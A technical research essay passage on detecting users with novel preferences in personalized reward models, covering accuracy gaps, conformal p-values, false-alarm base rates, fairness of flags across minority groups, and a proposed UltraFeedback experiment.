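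A small gap between a model's accuracy on seen and unseen users doesn't by itself show that the model generalizes well, because a model that doesn't personalize at all will have one too. The shared reward has no information about individual users, so its accuracies on the two groups differ only by chance. VPL also has a small gap on PersonalLLM, but it predicts both groups less accurately than the shared reward does.

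Accuracy can be much lower on unseen users even when their tastes aren't unusual. PReF scores 94.4% on seen PersonalLLM users and 81.1% on unseen ones, although both groups' tastes came from the same distribution. The model had 45 comparisons from each seen user and only nine from each unseen user. The VRF paper also reports that PReF's accuracy on new users rises as they supply more comparisons, so the difference in data probably explains most of the 13-point gap.

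Average accuracy, like average calibration, can hide poor performance on a few novel users. If VRF's accuracy fell to 50% for 10 of the 1,000 unseen PersonalLLM users, its average accuracy would drop by 0.45 percentage points, about as large as VRF's existing gap.

The VRF paper compares seen and unseen users in PRISM by finding the basis with the largest weight for each user. The two groups have similar distributions across the bases, and the paper concludes that the bases generalize to unseen users. That is reasonable for two random halves of one population, but VRF's softmax gives every user a dominant basis, including a user far from all the bases. A plot of these distributions would therefore look the same even if a few of the unseen users were novel.

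### The weak signal in real preferences

On PRISM, a shared reward model that uses no information about the user correctly predicts 60.2% of new users' choices. VRF predicts 61.6%, so its personalization adds 1.4 points. VPL scores 1.4 points below the shared model, so this dataset gives no evidence that its embedding contains useful information about users' tastes. A detector built on that embedding would probably respond to something else, such as topic.

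The weak signal limits fit scores too. Suppose a developer has 50 held-out choices per user and counts how many match VRF's predictions. If half of novel users' choices match, the AUROC is about 0.88. If novel users share the majority's preferences and 60.2% of their choices match, as under the shared reward, the AUROC is 0.56. At that match rate, Wald's sequential test with 5% error rates would need about 6,400 choices per user.

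This calculation treats all predictions as equally confident, and some novel users will disagree with the majority more strongly. Still, a bigger network is unlikely to solve the problem. In the VRF paper, replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised overall PRISM accuracy by only 0.7 points. Crowdworkers' scores may be inconsistent, or a handful of comparisons may reveal little about a person. The published accuracies can't separate these causes. Repeated questions would help, but the evaluation doesn't include them.

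### Grey sheep

This problem is older in recommender systems, which suggest films or songs based on the ratings of similar people. Researchers use the term "grey sheep" for a user who resembles no one else. The survey *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) distinguishes grey sheep from "cold start" users, about whom the system has too little information.

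*Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), a literature review, defines grey sheep more usefully, as users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any reference group. The newcomer in the running example, who cares only about citations, fits this definition when citations are unrelated to length and warmth, because she then agrees with members of every known type on about half of the pairs. A random clicker fits it equally well. But the definition excludes a mirror-image user, who consistently disagrees with one group, so a grey-sheep detector could miss someone whom a distance score would find.

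Clustering is a common way to look for grey sheep. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) describes an earlier system that identified them with k-means, then based their recommendations on their own profiles and everyone else's on the clusters. It worked in a test with simulated grey sheep, but the test doesn't show how many real ones it would find or how many ordinary users it would mistake for grey sheep. There may be little recent work on the problem, since the 2022 review found no current paper-recommendation method that mentioned it.

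The practice of comparing users' choices directly, without an embedding, could transfer to reward models. The method in *CoPL* already does something similar by scoring how well each training user's predicted preferences match a new user's choices. A new user who scores low against every training user would be a candidate grey sheep. However, these scores rely on the model's predictions. A direct comparison requires users to have judged the same pairs, which is rare in PRISM because each user holds their own conversations.

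### An experiment that could settle it

The four-type version of UltraFeedback has most of what is needed for a proper test. A researcher could train on three types (such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following), withhold the fourth (truthfulness), and measure how well each novelty score separates users of the fourth type from new users of the first three. The researcher should repeat this with each type withheld, because some will be easier to detect than others. If truthfulness and honesty scores nearly always favour the same response, for example, a truthfulness user has nearly the same preferences as an honesty user. The researcher should therefore report how often each withheld type agrees with its closest training type.

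SPL is a sensible first model to test, since VPL's posterior collapsed in every run on the four-type data in Kim and Kim's experiments. Their smaller SPL model took 13.6 GPU-hours to train on that data. Withholding each of the four types in turn, with three random seeds per type, would take about 160 GPU-hours, so compute is not a serious obstacle.

The experiment should go back to the existing dataset's unfiltered data and select pairs without using the withheld type's scores. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all four types agree or have no preference. If three types agree on a pair that remains, the fourth must disagree or have no preference. When the fourth is the withheld type, its users would never agree with the training types when those three agree, which would make them look far easier to detect than they are.

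The other change is to make the simulated users' choices probabilistic. Everyone should answer the same questions, so that topic can't explain a difference in position. But an UltraFeedback type always picks the response with the higher score, so two users of the same type would give identical answers and receive identical embeddings. A better simulation would use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the score gap into a probability of choosing each response. The researcher could also draw 500 sets of questions and have a simulated user of every type answer each set. With 1,500 known users and 500 withheld ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.015.

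Three more groups would serve as controls:

- Random answerers, to see whether a score detects new tastes or only unpredictability.
- Inverted answerers, who reject whatever a known type would choose, to test the mirror-image case separately.
- Known users with a quarter of their answers flipped, to measure how often carelessness causes a false alarm.

Each group needs its own AUROC against ordinary known users. The researcher should also compare the withheld type directly with the random answerers.

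An experiment should compare distance from the training users, posterior spread and fit at totals of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 choices per user. Distance and spread can use all of a user's choices. Measuring fit requires some choices to place the user and others to check the predictions, for instance half for each. All three scores need a baseline of known users who answered the same number of questions. The researcher should also decide in advance whether a wide or a narrow posterior counts as unusual, because switching after seeing the results could turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

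Even the fit score may do only moderately well. SPL predicts about 62% of choices on the four-type data, and a shared reward predicts about 57%. If SPL predicted 62% of choices for each of the three training types and 57% for the withheld type, the AUROC with 25 test choices would be about 0.64. If it predicted only half of the withheld type's choices, the AUROC would be about 0.8.

A poor result on UltraFeedback could therefore come from a bad score or a bad reward model. The Pets dataset would help to tell which, because SPL predicts its users' choices perfectly. The researcher could add a type of user who prefers rabbits to birds, and include that comparison in the reference sets. If the score missed this user, a weak reward model would not be the cause.

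The results at two and five choices would matter most for evaluating the embedding. The fit score is then based on only one or two predictions, so distance or spread has the best chance of adding useful information.

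## Where should the threshold be set, and who bears the errors?

The right threshold depends on what happens to the users who are flagged. If only 1% of users are novel, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags, and many of its mistakes may fall on users with rare but known tastes. A low threshold is reasonable if flagged users are only asked a few extra questions, but withdrawing personalization requires much stronger evidence.

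### From a score to a false-alarm rate

A novelty score of 3.7 means nothing until the developer knows how often ordinary users reach 3.7. To find out, the developer can score a calibration set, a group of known-type users whose choices played no part in training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to turn this comparison into a p-value. If the n calibration users score s₁, …, sₙ and the new user scores s, the conformal p-value is

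$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}.$$

With 99 calibration users, a new user who also belongs to a known type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. They have a 5% chance of landing in the top five, which gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. Flagging everyone at or below 0.05 therefore produces a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is true even if the scores are random numbers, but random scores would also catch only 5% of novel users. The smallest possible p-value is 1/100 = 0.01, for a user who outscores all 99. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration users.

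This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new user and the calibration users could swap places without changing the probability of any set of scores. As *ConfHit* (2026) notes, the score must also be trained independently of the calibration data. A model usually predicts the users it was trained on too well, so calibrating on them would make other people of the same types look novel.

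The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 99 users in the set, about one developer in ten would have a true rate above 8%. With 999 users, the rate typically stays within about 0.7 points of 5%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that keeps the rate at or below its target for a chosen share of developers, though it can miss more outliers.

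Novel users hidden in the calibration set can also make others like them harder to detect. Suppose three of the 99 calibration users are novel and outscore everyone else. At a threshold of 0.01, a new user of the same kind is flagged only if they outscore those three as well, which happens a quarter of the time. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) confirms that contamination usually makes the test too cautious. It also warns against just deleting the suspicious cases. If all 99 users were ordinary and the developer deleted the top five, a nominal 5% threshold would flag 9% of ordinary users. It is safer to investigate the suspicious users and remove only those confirmed to be novel.

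### Why calibration must match the questions

Suppose a user's score is the share of the model's predictions that their choices contradict, and known users average 20%. A developer calibrates on people with 50 test choices and flags anyone who scores at least 32%, which includes 3% of known users. If the developer applies the same threshold to people with only five test choices, two contradictions are enough for a flag, and the false-alarm rate rises to 26%.

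The kind of question matters just as much. If new users answer 50 questions about closer pairs, on which known users contradict 30% of predictions, the same threshold flags 43% of the new users. A threshold on posterior spread has the same weakness, since one set using people with 20 informative answers will flag nearly everyone who has given three.

The remedy is to put calibration users through the same procedure as new users, which is easy with a fixed questionnaire. If the system chooses each question based on earlier answers, as PReF does, it needs to choose the calibration users' questions that way too. Cutting long histories to the length of a new user's helps match the number of questions but not the kind.

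### Most flags are wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 users are novel, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 novel users and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If π is the share of users who are novel, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)a}.$$

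| Novel users | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |

The last row uses the error rates from the earlier example with four test choices, a number closer to what a short survey allows. The answer depends heavily on the true share of novel users, which nobody knows.

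An experiment on photographs shows the same effect. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tests a score meant to find birds on an unusual background, such as landbirds on water. Such images made up 5% of the training set. The method flagged 70% of them and only about 6% of the rest, but just 169 of the 462 images it flagged had an unusual background.

Developers can also control the share of false flags directly. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m users and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m. The procedure flags the k users with the smallest p-values, and on average at most a fraction q of the flags are false. With 10,000 users and q at 10%, flagging 100 people requires p-values of 0.001 or less. With 99 calibration users, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01,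 so the procedure would almost never flag anyone. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of false flags that hold at all thresholds at once, so a developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

A second test is often more practical. If the 590 flagged users take another test with the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it flags 90 of the novel users and 25 of the known ones, so 78% of the flags are right. The errors won't be entirely unrelated, though, because both tests may well wrongly flag a careless user or one with a rare taste.

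### What a wrong flag costs

| Response | If the user is of a known type | If the user is novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ask more questions | They answer a few unnecessary questions | The answers may confirm the flag and reveal the missing taste |
| Use the shared model | They lose the benefit of personalization | They avoid confident wrong guesses, but may get equally bad predictions |
| Collect more data for retraining | The developer spends money on ordinary choices | The next model can learn the taste |
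| Decline to personalize, or refuse to answer | They get worse service for no reason | They get no help, though this may limit harm if they are hostile |

If 16% of flags are right, there are 5.2 wrong flags for every right one. Responding to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a novel user at least 5.2 times as much as it harms a known one. Asking the user questions probably meets this standard. One question could be "What do you look for in an answer?" The newcomer who cares only about citations might reply "sources".

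Collecting more data from the 590 flagged users is also easy to justify, because 95 of them are novel, while a random sample of the same size would include about six novel users. *One Adapts to Any* similarly gives hard-to-fit users more weight in training, but it describes them as users with "unique or inconsistent feedback", so some of the extra weight goes to noise.

The shared model is a risky fallback for users with unusual tastes because it mostly reflects common ones. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on DSP, a dataset they adapted to have five preference types, three of them held by only 5% of users each. The shared reward predicted 79% of choices for the two common types but only 31% for the three rare ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

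### Whose choices look abnormal

Personalization did not solve this problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In their other dataset, a version of PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support in the population.

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
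| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

These minority tastes are rare but present in the training data, so flagging these users as novel would be a false alarm. Suppose a developer uses VPL on PersonalLLM and flags anyone who contradicts at least 12 of 20 predictions. If VPL predicts each user's choices as accurately as it does for their group on average, the test flags 24% of the minority and about one in a million of the majority. Nearly all the false alarms therefore fall on the minority, which the overall false-alarm rate of 3.6% doesn't show. A novel user who matches half the predictions has a 25% chance of being flagged, hardly more than a minority user.

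PAFO trains a reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce their judgments. It needs group labels only during training. Because this single model is more accurate, the developer could lower the threshold to seven contradictions while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 3.3%, which would raise the chance of catching the same novel user from 25% to 94%. The false alarms would still be uneven, with the test flagging 21% of the minority and only 0.1% of the majority.

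Raising the threshold may make false alerts more uneven across groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) simulates a screening system on census data that flags people who match a minimum number of attributes. With a minimum of three, the most exposed group had 4.1 times the false-alert rate of the least exposed. With a minimum of seven, both rates were far lower, but the most exposed group's rate was 107 times the least exposed group's.

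Distance scores can be unfair in a more direct way, because they measure rarity. If a known type in the running example had only five training users, a nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 would have to include five people from other types. A typical member of that type would score 1.4, while members of common types would score 0. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested four outlier detectors on simulated populations and found that all of them could treat groups unfairly, including one designed for fairness. The causes included group size and natural differences between groups in how much their members vary.

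Not all the evidence points this way. *P-GenRM* reports 65.3% accuracy on PRISM overall and 65.2% when every user group counts equally, although the groups differ greatly in size. But the method formed those groups by clustering its own preference representations, so the people it represents badly may not form a group of their own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explain little of the variation in how consistently people rate responses. False alarms caused by inconsistent ratings may therefore not be concentrated in any demographic group.

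### Calibrating by group

Comparing each user only with calibration users from the same group would give every group the same false-alarm rate. For VPL on PersonalLLM, this would protect the minority but make it impossible to detect novel users compared with that group. The model correctly predicts about half of the choices of both minority and novel users, so the score can't separate them at any threshold.

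The developer also has to know which group a new user belongs to. A demographic label might be available, but Zhao and colleagues stress that rare preferences need not follow demographic lines. If the group is a preference type, the developer would have to infer it from the same choices the detector evaluates.

The detector is hard to calibrate for small groups, and even checking its error rate for them is hard. A threshold of 1% requires 99 calibration users from each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity looks. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of one group instead of the intended 5%. With ten known users from that group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the problem only about a third of the time.

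Equal error rates may not lead to equal outcomes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people sets of possible answers from a model to help them make decisions. Making the sets equally reliable for every group increased the disparity in the resulting decisions. They did not study novelty detection, but a developer who passes flags to human reviewers should measure what the reviewers do with them.

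### Rare values and bad intent

Poddar and colleagues hope that VPL can serve people with different but equally valid values, such as collectivists and individualists. To do this, the system must adapt to unusual people. But Poddar and colleagues also propose that it look for rare behaviour and refuse when uncertainty stays high, which could lead it to restrict these people instead.

The system can't decide which to do from the score. Suppose two people prefer blunt, detailed answers about drug doses. One is a nurse who works with addicts, and the other wants to poison someone. If they make the same choices on the same questions, they get the same embedding, posterior spread and fit score. The poisoner can also avoid detection by answering the survey like a typical user, whereas the nurse has no reason to disguise her preferences.

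*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares methods for removing spammers from data labelled by crowdworkers. Many of the methods were about equally accurate at identifying spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers' answers looked much like those of good annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) does better in simulations by modelling systematic disagreement between subpopulations, but it performs worse when too few minority annotators have labelled an item.

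Excluding unusual people from the training data can also change what the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. It is still unclear whether such filtering improves a reward model.

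Poddar and colleagues also suggest that the system's designer could list topics on which the model should not personalize at all. A rule about poisons would apply equally to every user. It might frustrate the nurse, but it wouldn't treat an unusual taste as evidence of bad intent, and the poisoner couldn't escape it by imitating a typical user.

### Should developers flag users at all?

Flagging can catch failures that don't show up in the model's average accuracy. Without a detector, the newcomer who cares about citations may keep getting long answers with no sources. Flagging also saves effort, because asking eight follow-up questions of only the 590 flagged users would take 4,720 answers, compared with 80,000 for all 10,000 users.

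The case against flagging users is that most flags are wrong and many may fall on ordinary people with rare tastes. If staff can follow up only a fixed number of cases, false alarms also take places that could have gone to new kinds of user. A developer can get some of the benefits without singling anyone out by inviting every user to say what they want, using topic rules for dangerous requests, and improving the model's accuracy on rare preferences.

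These objections are hard to answer if a flag leads to refusal, because the mistakes then harm the people personalization was supposed to help. They matter much less if a flag leads only to a question or an invitation to provide more data.
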